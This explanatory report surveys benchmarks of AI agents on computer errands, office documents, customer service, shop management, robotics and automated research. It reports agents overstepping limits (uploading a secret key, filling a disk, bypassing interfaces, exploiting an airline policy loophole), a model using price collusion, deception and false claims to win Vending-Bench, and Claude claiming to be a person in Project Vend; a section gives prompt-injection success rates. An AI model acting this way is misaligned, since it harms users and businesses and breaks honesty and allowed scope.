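In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20 to 24% of the OSWorld tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeds at 50% of software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. OSWorld is the stricter test, since one wrong field out of 27 fails a task. But the gap in results is so large that a time horizon measured on software tasks clearly cannot be used as one for computer errands.

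How long a task takes a person also explains less about how hard it is for agents here. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents too, and 44% were hard. For example, one booking page has a pop-up that keeps moving. A person closes it without thinking, but the agent takes a screenshot, works out where the close button is and clicks there after the button has moved.

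More often, according to XLANG Lab, agents could handle each step but lost track of the overall task. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was busy with another request, and a later message changed the budget and the vendor. Agents tended to continue with the old plan. They also submitted a visa form with financial evidence missing, although they could have asked for it. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of their activity.

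Some agents did damage while carrying out their tasks. One uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret access key that was in one of the files. Another saw that the computer had 398 MB of disk space left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. In about a third of their runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface, for instance by pulling data directly from the browser.

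OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases on an internal set of computer tasks it chose to provoke mistakes of this kind, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI was testing its own new product, so the result needs outside confirmation, but a ninefold drop from Sol to Astra is unlikely to be noise.

### Office documents and freelance projects

The best-known test for office documents is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience turned their own work into tasks, covering 44 occupations. Experts then compare a model's document with a professional's and say which is better, without knowing who made which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied just under half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about 71% in December 2025.

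A document can win in this test and still be unfit to use, because both versions may contain errors and an expert can prefer the one with the worse error if it reads better. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, derives a rating from the same tasks that is even further from a pass rate, because it ranks models against one another. In June 2026, CodingFleet listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,932 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,769. On the chess-style scale these ratings use, that gap means Fable 5's document would win about 72% of the time, though both documents could be unusable.

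OpenAI now has a harder internal version of GDPval, called GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came out within weeks of GDPval, and its results looked far worse for AI. It tested AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including video animation, architecture and game development. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Many projects needed drawings, sound or video, which models handled badly at the time, and a project failed if any important part of it did. The figure is more than a year old, so it is not a good measure of today's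 models.

Scores on newer tests vary just as much. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models on long professional tasks in 11 fields, and the best model scored 12%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) adds that the best model was Claude Opus 5.5, that agents had up to eight hours per task, and that every model scored zero in law. On Snorkel AI's own test of legal work, the best model scores 46%. The best pass rate is 47% on Agents' Last Exam, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes as more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, and 16% on MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets.

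A low score on a new test is weak evidence that models are bad at the work. People who build tests want them to last, so they look for tasks that current models fail. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the GDPx tasks, and safety filters blocked some models on tasks in fields such as biology. The scores still rule out the claim that models already do professional work reliably, but they are much less useful for estimating what share of an ordinary week's work a model could do.

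For its new test of everyday tasks, OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 people about what they wanted from an assistant, and about 100 users wrote tasks and the criteria for judging them, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. The tasks included finding a kindergarten after a move and planning meals for a parent with diabetes. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, and GPT-5.2 from nine months earlier scored 49%. The test comes closest to measuring the kind of assistant that Gates and Suleyman forecast, though OpenAI both runs the test and sells the assistant.

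### Customer service and repeated trials

Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, published a test called τ-bench in 2024. A language model plays a customer with a request, such as returning a pair of shoes. The agent has a database of orders and a written company policy that it must follow even if the customer objects. At the end, software checks whether the database is in the right state. The best model at launch, GPT-4o, solved fewer than half of the tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model scored above 90% for retail and above 99% for telecoms on a successor test, τ²-bench.

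At that level, the test itself can be at fault when a model fails. In one task, an airline's rules forbid changes to basic-economy tickets, and the answer marked correct is to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules allowed an upgrade to a better cabin, where passengers could change their flights. It upgraded the passenger, then changed the flight, and failed the task. Anthropic's system card, the report it publishes with each model, describes this as the discovery of a policy loophole, though the airline might object to it.

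Sierra's more lasting contribution was a second score, which counts only the tasks that an agent solves in all k runs. A company that uses an agent for customer support will get the same kind of request thousands of times, so it needs to know whether the agent handles it correctly every time. If the agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the runs are independent, the expected score is the average of pᵢᵏ over all tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task would have an expected score of 0.9⁸, or 43%, over eight runs. GPT-4o solved under 25% of the retail tasks in all eight runs.

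Many AI companies instead report the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in several tries. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task on any given run solves 99.6% of tasks at least once in eight runs, but only 0.4% of them all eight times. One success in eight is enough for a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, but a customer who asks for a refund gets only the first run.

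Failures can also be concentrated in certain tasks, as GPT-5's were in METR's tests. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth will solve 90% of tasks in all eight runs, compared with 43% for an agent that has a 90% chance of solving each task on each run.

Few developers publish such scores, but OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test with questions about real spreadsheets and reports. According to IBTimes UK, Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average score on a single attempt must therefore be between 62.5%, if it always fails the other questions, and 91%, if all questions are equally hard for it.

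### Models that run a shop

Most of these tests end within hours. The company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench to test whether a model can keep a business going. In this simulation, a model runs a vending machine for months, emailing suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. In the first version, from early 2025, the best model made money on average, but some of its runs failed. Typically the model acted as if a delivery had arrived when it had not, and never recovered. In one run it treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

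In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and operates for a simulated year. According to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), a blog summary, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $8,017, and the previous best was $5,478. More thinking does not always improve the results of later models. In a correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notes that the model did best at its "high" thinking setting rather than its maximum.

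The same summary lists price collusion, deception and false claims among the tactics Opus 4.6 tried in order to win. The test's instructions encourage this by telling the model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. But a business owner might well give the same instruction without meaning to allow price-fixing. The higher profit shows that models have become much better at following a coherent plan over a simulated year, but it overstates how well they would run a real company, where some of that profit would be illegal.

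In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small self-service one in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month, while people did the physical work. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claude ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into repeated discounts. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

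The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went better. Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5 ran the shop, with branches in New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. The models also had better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and a procedure that made them check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to the procedure. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less because it approved most requests for lenient treatment.

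Because the models and the tools changed together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from better models. The remaining errors were in judgment rather than arithmetic. Claude was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that US law bans onion futures, and it offered a security job at less than the minimum wage. An ordinary shopkeeper might not know about the onion ban either, but would probably be slower to agree to such an odd contract.

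### Agents that take orders from strangers

Prompt injections use hidden instructions to fool an agent, and their success rate depends on the agent's task and how many times the attacker can try. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts worked against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, they succeeded within 200 attempts in 57.1% of cases.

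Newer models resist prompt injection far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's finding that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Even so, a model that gets through 129 scenarios without a failure could have a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual 95% standard. That is about seven times the one error in 300 that the traveller in the flight example could accept, and a successful attack may harm her much more than a wrong ticket. Real attacks are also not a random sample, because attackers can send the same hidden line to a million inboxes and keep only the versions that work. In developers' own tests, at least, prompt injection went from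 almost always succeeding to rarely succeeding against the best models within about half a year, but those tests are too small to show that it is rare enough for unattended payments.

### What the tests leave out

Nearly all of these tests give the agent a clear goal. Only 6 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 depend on whether the agent asks the user a question. In OpenAI's test of everyday tasks, people could propose only tasks for which they could show they knew what a good answer looked like. Someone who tells an assistant to "sort out the Lisbon trip" often doesn't know what she wants until she sees the options, and a checklist written in advance can't score how well the assistant handles that.

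The tests also mostly leave out other people. The simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 answers from a fixed set of facts, and the situation changes while the agent works in only ten tasks. Real customers bargain, forget and play tricks, as Anthropic's staff did with the shop. Leaving people out can make a test easier, but it can also make it harder, because real colleagues point out mistakes, and some of the errors that fail a task in a test would be corrected in an office.

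The tests also rarely consider how much harm a mistake does. XLANG Lab reports damage such as the leaked access key separately from the score. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that IBTimes UK describes, is stricter. Its main measure gives zero to any document with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. Most tests give the same zero to an agent that stops halfway and one that pays the wrong person. An assistant that finishes 40% of errands and asks about the rest could be quite useful, but it would rank well below one that finishes 90% and occasionally empties a bank account.

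## Tests of robots controlled by language models

Like an office agent, a robot clearing a table has to decide what to do next, but it also has to move its hands accurately enough to do it. In the main simulated test of household tasks, a top system now completes about two tasks in five, up from one in eight a year earlier. Results on real robots are scarcer and cover shorter tasks.

### From a camera image to a motor command

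The older way to run a robot with a language model is to let the model choose from a list of ready-made skills. Google's SayCan, from 2022, multiplied two estimates for each skill and chose the skill with the highest product. The language model estimated how useful the skill would be as the next step, and a second network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from where it stood. If someone says "clear the table", "pick up the plate" might get 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.2 for success because the plate is out of reach, for a product of 0.12. "Go to the table" might get 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot goes to the table first. The robot can't scrape dried egg off the plate unless the list includes a skill for that.

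Google's RT-2 (2023) could write out movements much as it wrote words, so it did not need the list. Google built it by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further on recordings of robots. The result was an early vision-language-action model (VLA). *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a survey of the field, credits the web training with letting such robots recognise household items that nobody had taught them to handle.

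Many newer robots combine the two methods. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Figure's Helix and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, a language model plans and a VLA moves the arms. The robotics start-up Physical Intelligence has published the code and weights of its VLA, π0.5, so other groups can build on it and describe in detail how it works, as *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) does.

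Larchenko's version of π0.5 takes one picture from a camera in the robot's head and one from each wrist. It shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and converts it into 256 tokens, the units that a language model normally uses for pieces of words. It adds tokens for the task (for example, clearing the table), the stage of the task (picking up a cup) and the current position of every joint. A vision-language model with about two billion parameters processes these tokens. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces 30 movement commands, enough for one second. Each command consists of 21 numbers: three for the wheeled base, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.

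The action expert begins with random numbers and removes the randomness step by step, a method called flow matching. In training, software mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε:

x(t) = (1 − t) × a + t × ε

At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture and the camera images and learns to predict the difference ε − a. To produce a new movement, it starts from noise and subtracts the predicted difference in small steps. If the right value for one joint is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0, the difference is 0.8, and 20 steps of 0.04 lead to 0.2. Because it starts from noise, the network can produce one of several good movements instead of their average. A robot can grasp a cup from the left or from the right, but the average of those two movements would drive the gripper into the cup.

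The robot executes the first 26 commands at double speed, which takes less than half a second, and then takes new pictures. If the cup has slipped, the next batch of commands starts from where the cup is now.

This only works if the network is fast. Larchenko's policy (a program that turns observations into actions) needs about a tenth of a second per batch. A large language model that reasons before it acts is far slower. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the same simulated robot, an attempt took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the movements themselves. A robot that paused that long while holding a full cup at an angle would have spilled it. Developers therefore use the slow model to choose the steps and the fast one to control the movements. Many also choose a small planner. Figure's planner has seven billion parameters, and Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that folding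 clothes and unloading dishwashers do not yet need a more capable one.

### A hundred household tasks in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly competition run from Stanford, tests whether a simulated robot with two arms and a wheeled base can do household tasks on its own. The 2026 edition had 100 tasks in seven simulated homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. For training, entrants got 200 demonstrations of each task, about 1,950 hours in all, recorded by people teleoperating the robot in the simulator. The robot may take 1.5 times as long as the average demonstration of the task. Demonstrations averaged about six minutes, so the typical limit is around nine.

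The challenge reports two scores, much like the binary and partial scores of OSWorld 2.0. Full success means the robot met every condition of the task. The Q-score is the share of conditions it met, so a robot that puts away four of five toys gets 0.8.

The winning team in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed 12.4% of the hidden tests, with a Q-score of 0.26, according to the competition's *Challenge Leaderboard*. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that their system, which came second in 2026, completed 41.2%, with a Q-score of 0.615. The two success rates aren't directly comparable because half of the 2026 tasks were new, but the tests probably didn't become easier, since the time limit fell from twice the human average to 1.5 times. The 2025 winner raised its Q-score from 0.26 to 0.37 on the 50 tasks that both editions share, but finished ninth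 in 2026.

| System | Full success | Q-score | Test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of 2025 | 12.4% | 0.260 | 50 tasks, 10 hidden tests each | Organisers |
| He and colleagues, second in 2026 | 41.2% | 0.615 | 100 tasks, 20 hidden tests each | Organisers |
| Larchenko and colleagues, ninth in 2026 | 27.3% | 0.446 | 100 tasks, 10 public tests each | The team itself |

The organisers' figures deserve more weight than the teams' own, because entrants can adjust a system to the public tests. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge rules limited the hidden tests to the top few submissions because the organisers lacked the computing power to run every submission.

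In the hidden tests, the robot attempts the tasks it trained on, with the objects in new places. It can fail when the changes are larger. In 2025, the winning team's policy had a Q-score of 0.76 on cooking bacon, but a year later it scored zero. In seven of the ten tests, the bacon tray was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 cm below its position in every training demonstration. The policy also failed the other three tests, so the lower shelf doesn't fully explain the score. Still, a home robot has to be able to handle food that people have put back on a different shelf.

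Larchenko and colleagues also watched recordings of ten tasks from both years and noted why the robot had failed. The rate of full success rose from 20% to 36%. Errors in the order of steps dropped from 13 episodes to 7, and the robot fell over less often. Failures of dexterity, mostly inaccurate picking up and putting down, stayed at around 30 episodes, partly because the robot now gets further into a task and so reaches more of the difficult grasps. They made up roughly half of all failures in 2026.

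Adding a slow planner to a fast policy has helped a little. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes a system in which a 27-billion-parameter model watches for failures and works out what the next attempt should change. A trained adapter then turns that correction into different movements. In the developers' own run of the 100 public tasks, this raised the full success rate from 40.6% to 45.4%. Larchenko's team tried a simpler version, in which GPT-6.1 Sol watched the cameras and called in GPT-6 Astra for short rescues, but found no gain it could attribute to the rescues. On two tasks that require attaching one part to another, the combined system scored zero in all eight tests because control returned after each rescue to a policy that could not do the precise step.

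### A general-purpose model at the controls

Larchenko's team then removed the learned policy from 14 tasks and gave GPT-6 Astra full control of the robot. Astra, whose weights had not been trained on the challenge, had a mean Q-score of 0.639 on these tasks, compared with 0.108 for the policy.

Astra controls the robot through three tools, as a coding agent controls a computer. One returns camera images and the robot's joint positions, another returns the 3D position of the point shown at each pixel, and the third moves the robot towards a goal such as "gripper here, half open". Ordinary control software converts the goal into joint movements 30 times a second and stops if the arm is blocked. Astra gets no contact or force readings, so it has to infer from images and finger positions whether the robot is holding something.

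Before the test, Astra practises on other arrangements of the same task. It lists the difficult parts, saves the scene just before one of them, tries that part, and checks which conditions of the goal hold. After several failures, it studies how people did that part in the demonstrations, restores the scene and tries again. When an attempt works, it writes down the exact commands. In the test, a copy of Astra starts with these notes but cannot save the scene or check the goal. During the last two days of practice, 8 of 17 first attempts on a new arrangement succeeded with the notes alone.

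The comparison of 0.639 with 0.108 overstates Astra's advantage, because the team chose tasks on which Astra had already done better in trials or the policy had scored about zero. In a fairer test, reported by He and colleagues, another developer, SenseNova, had Astra attempt all 100 tasks once each, with notes prepared from the demonstrations. Astra completed 37%. With only 100 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere between about 28% and 47%, a range that includes the 41.2% of He's specially trained system.

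Two other groups got similar results on a few tasks from the 2025 challenge. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents practised six tasks for 128 episodes each. Their average Q-score over ten tests per task was 46.5%, with 100% on one task and 9% on another. *RoboHarness* (2026) gave a general model called Qwen3.8-Flash-Next visual tools and prompts that a person had written for each task. In five tests per task, the model scored 0.87 at picking up rubbish, slightly more than the best specialised model. It scored 0.40 at turning on a radio, where the challenge's runner-up scored 1.0.

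These scores don't show what Astra could do in a real kitchen. The simulation pauses while Astra thinks, but a real frying pan would keep heating. The simulated depth camera's position measurements were also never off by more than about a thousandth of a millimetre, while real depth cameras are often off by millimetres. Switching to depth measurements was one of the most helpful changes, because Astra had missed grasps by centimetres when it estimated positions from ordinary pictures. Even with near-perfect measurements, it had trouble with pouring and with placing objects precisely.

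Cost and speed are further obstacles. Each of Astra's attempts cost tens of dollars, whereas a full 1,000-attempt evaluation of the learned policy cost about $300. SenseNova's system needed over 400 minutes per task, including preparation. He's team left out such agents because the challenge requires at least one response per second. Larchenko's team suggests training a fast policy on what the slow agent works out, which would remove most of the cost, but it ran out of time to try this.

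Astra's results still matter for the forecasts. General-purpose models improve quickly, mostly because of demand from other industries, and robots now benefit from part of that improvement without extra work. A year earlier, both leading entries in the challenge depended on a model trained specifically to move robots.

### Trials on real robots

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also reports a test on real robots, covering 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, including storage, food preparation and tool use. With 20 trials per task, the group's own vision-language-action model succeeded in 139 of 240 trials (58%) and π0.5 in 64 (27%). Nobody corrected the robots' plans during these trials. The group's model succeeds in 94% of trials in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test of short two-handed tasks. Because the tasks differ, the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of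 moving from simulation to real robots, but it is a reason to expect lower scores in the real world.

In a longer test, the robot made pour-over coffee, which takes about four minutes. It often failed when handling the paper filter. When it just tried again, it recovered from 14% of failures at one step and 8% at another. With an added component that takes recent history into account, it recovered from 94% and 82%, so most of the failed recoveries had come from retrying in the same way. However, the group could concentrate on these two steps, and nobody can prepare a robot this way for every step of every household task.

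Since the group ran π0.5 itself, an outside comparison would be more convincing. In RoboArena, as He and colleagues describe it, evaluators at different laboratories run two policies on real robots and judge which did better without knowing which is which, so their loyalties don't affect the ranking. But a ranking doesn't show how often a policy succeeds, and the best one may still fail most of the time. In another comparison, RoboDojo, GPT-6 Astra did better than 40 public robot policies across 42 tasks, though it was still weak at precise and fast movements.

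### Passing the butter

Robots also fail at tasks that don't require hands. Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine tests, designed Butter-Bench to test the planner alone. It used a small wheeled robot without arms, so that a language model could control it with simple commands such as "drive", "rotate" and "take a photo". The robot had to find a delivery of groceries in an office, work out which bag held the butter, take it to a person and wait until that person had picked it up. Andon Labs ran six tasks, five times per model. The full errand had a limit of 15 minutes, and the robot could ask up to ten questions. Three people who had not seen the building did the same tasks remotely with the same tools.

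The people completed 95% of the tasks (17 of 18 attempts), and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% (12 of 30). That gap is much too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 11 of 30, so the differences between the leading models could be due to chance.

Models did worst on tasks that required paying attention to people. In one task, the recipient had left the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice and ask where he was. All six models failed every time. Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove off to its charger six seconds later, before anybody could have taken the butter. The models also had trouble with spatial reasoning. Claude turned back and forth to get a better look at a bag, became disoriented and gave up. Early in testing, the robot drove down stairs because the model had not been told that the robot had wheels. Telling it solved most of that problem,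 but as Sharrock and colleagues point out, nobody can list every physical limit of a more complicated robot in advance.

Training for robots did not help. Google's Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini adapted to physical reasoning, completed only 27% of the tasks.

All these models date from 2025, and their successors may well do better. Astra's long runs in simulation suggest that getting lost is now less of a problem. But the BEHAVIOR tests don't include a person waiting for a delivery, so they provide little evidence about whether newer models notice when someone has left the room.

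### The 100,000-year data gap

*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, August 2025) gives the best-known argument that useful general-purpose robots are a long way off. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes machines that sort parcels. He writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and look at all the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video together with the motor commands that produced the movement, and the largest such dataset he knew of contained about one year of data.

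At one year of data per year, a robot equivalent of ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away. Goldberg does not expect it to take that long. Companies can collect data faster by running more robots, and the time needed is easy to work out. If N robots each record for 16 hours a day, they collect N × 16/24 years of data per year, so closing the gap takes

100,000 / (N × 16/24) years

Closing the gap would take 1,000 robots 150 years, or 100,000 robots 18 months. A fleet that starts at 1,000 and doubles every year would close it in a little over seven years. To close it in five, the fleet would have to grow about 3.2-fold every year and reach roughly 100,000 robots in the final year.

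The size of the fleet is therefore the deciding factor, and Goldberg sees a circular problem. Companies will deploy 100,000 general-purpose robots only if the robots are useful, but he argues that they won't be useful until the data exist. Paying people to operate the robots remotely would solve this problem, but running 100,000 robots for 16 hours a day would require about 200,000 operators working eight-hour shifts.

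Others in the field dispute that robots need so much data. A VLA gets much of its knowledge from the web, so it does not have to learn what a cup is from robot recordings. The BEHAVIOR demonstrations total 1,950 hours, less than a quarter of a year, and systems trained on them complete about 40% of 100 fairly long tasks. That would be impossible if robots needed anything near 100,000 years of data to learn a task. But the tests use the same 100 tasks as the demonstrations, and Goldberg's figure is for a robot that can do almost anything. The example of the bacon on the wrong shelf is closer to what he means.

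Simulation is the cheapest way to get more data. Larchenko's team ran six simulators on one graphics processor, and together they produced 1.1 years of experience per year. At that rate, about 90,000 processors could produce 100,000 years of experience in one year. That would be very expensive, but the largest AI companies already buy that many processors. Most of the experience would show a robot failing, so it would be of limited use as an example to copy. Astra may be able to help with that. The team cut the policy's failures into rescue tasks of 15 to 30 seconds, and Astra solved every one it tried.

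Goldberg writes that simulated training works well for robots that walk or fly, but that handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can measure or model accurately enough. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. The results so far don't settle whether he is right, because BEHAVIOR robots are trained and tested in simulation, where such errors cannot show up.

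Videos of people are the other large source. YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video, equal to a third of the gap. Goldberg doubts that software will soon be able to recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images. Some companies are relying on video anyway. At Tesla, workers fold T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras.

Video can also help without exact finger positions. He and colleagues built their system on Cosmos 3, a world action model, which learns to predict both how a scene will look next and how the robot should move. They cite experiments with a similar model, Fast-WAM, in which leaving out video prediction during training hurt performance more than leaving it out when the robot was running. These results suggest that the robot does not need to predict video while it works, but learns more about movement if it does so during training.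 They support the case for video, but do not show how many hours of video are worth one hour of robot data.

Some evidence also suggests that variety in the training tasks helps. Larchenko's policy, trained on 100 tasks, retries after a mistake more often and with less hesitation than the team's earlier policy, trained on 50, although neither training set contained examples of recovery. In one case, the robot dropped a beetroot, picked it up and carried on. Because the team also trained the newer policy for longer and fixed bugs, the team cannot say how much the additional tasks contributed. None of these results includes a curve relating years of data to success on unfamiliar tasks, so neither Goldberg nor his critics can turn the figure of 100,000 years into a date.

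Goldberg agrees that methods that learn from data will eventually work better. Until then, he recommends combining learned models with older engineering methods. He would put robots into narrow jobs and use the data they collect there to teach them related skills. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million parcels. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps. Goldberg has a stake in this approach, but Astra's results support it. Astra did well once the team gave it depth measurements and a conventional controller that calculates joint angles from geometry. In the team's experience, those tools mattered more than the wording of the prompts.

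### Whether hands need touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that companies such as Figure and Tesla are collecting the wrong kind of data, which is a more basic problem than having too little. People handle objects largely by touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and they register pressure, vibration and the first tiny slip of an object. Video records none of this, and teleoperation adds very little because the operator usually feels almost nothing of what the robot hand touches.

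Brooks cites an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops a match, fails to pick it up from the table and takes about four times as long to light one.

His second argument is that machine learning succeeded elsewhere by building on older technology for capturing sound, images and language. Speech recognition systems learn from sound that engineers have first processed with methods the telephone industry developed to keep what a listener needs. Image recognition and language models likewise build on cameras and writing, which people invented to record what they see and say. There is no comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back, so developers don't know what their robots should be learning from.

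The match experiment also partly supports the view that robots could do useful work without touch. The woman lit the match in under half a minute, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. For many household chores, a robot that takes four times as long as a person would be good enough. But the woman could still feel forces in her muscles and joints, which many robots measure badly, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. The experiment therefore shows that touch makes people much faster at delicate work, but not how far a machine could get without it.

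The strongest evidence against Brooks's argument comes from robots that work without a sense of touch. The coffee-making robot's action model uses camera images and joint positions, and it recovered from most of its failures with a thin paper filter. Astra had no information about contact but scored 1.0 at installing smoke detectors, compared with 0.10 for the learned policy. However, the smoke detectors were simulated, and the robots in the BEHAVIOR tests pick things up with two-part grippers that open and close like tongs. None of these tests required a robot to roll a match between its fingers or fasten a shirt button. They show that a gripper guided by vision can do more than Brooks's argument might suggest, but not whether cameras are enough for a hand with fingers.

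Researchers have also started to collect the data that Brooks says are missing. He praises a device from MIT that attaches a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers with their own and feels some of the resistance, while sensors in the robot hand record what it touches. Brooks expects such research to take years to produce a convincing demonstration, and more years to produce a product.

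In March 2025, Brooks wrote in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He repeated the forecast in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and said that he would judge it on 1 January 2036. Brooks has an interest in the outcome, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for investment with makers of humanoids. But he also has decades of practical experience. Rethink Robotics, an earlier company of his, sold thousands of robots that worked in factories around the world, and the hands it made for them were simple two-part grippers and suction cups.

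Brooks's forecast will probably come true as he worded it. He compares robots with human hands, a very high standard, and failures of dexterity are the only common kind that did not become rarer in the BEHAVIOR recordings between 2025 and 2026. But "pathetic" is vague enough to leave room for argument. Brooks also makes a riskier claim, that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. This claim could prove wrong well before 2036, because a humanoid that can only grip and carry might be profitable in a warehouse long before it can button a shirt.

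## Experiments and cases in automated research

Software can check whether a robot has put away the plates, but it often can't check a research result, because nobody knows the answer in advance. Research can be divided into five steps: choosing a question, designing a study, running it, analysing the results, and judging whether they answer the question. People still choose most of the questions, but agents can now design, run and analyse studies on their own for days at a time. The results are good when the agent can use a score or a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded, and much worse when it has to judge that for itself.

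Machines did some scientific research before large language models existed. In 2009, Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes might code for certain enzymes and tested them with its own laboratory equipment. Adam could work only on problems of that kind. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built on language models in 2024, was more general and wrote whole papers about machine learning. In 2025, three papers from its second version went to blind review at a conference workshop, and one scored high enough for acceptance.

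In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain why an accepted paper is weaker evidence than it may seem. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggest that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

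### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues therefore asked the people who knew each question best to judge the work. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave a central question from each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The findings were not on the web, so the agent could not look them up. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

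One question was about the personas language models take on and how well developers can control them. The other was about building a detector that warns users when the data in a table have changed too much for a prediction model to handle. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, graphics processors for experiments and full web access.

The agents handled almost all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine out of eleven of the team's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

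The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The authors found both agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But the agents gave up on them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on the detector discarded all six of its approaches within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this a "proof by example". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

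A separate copy of the model reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. It raised many of the objections that human experts later raised. The agents responded only by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Models may therefore be better at recognising weak research than at doing strong research. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have produced the same record.

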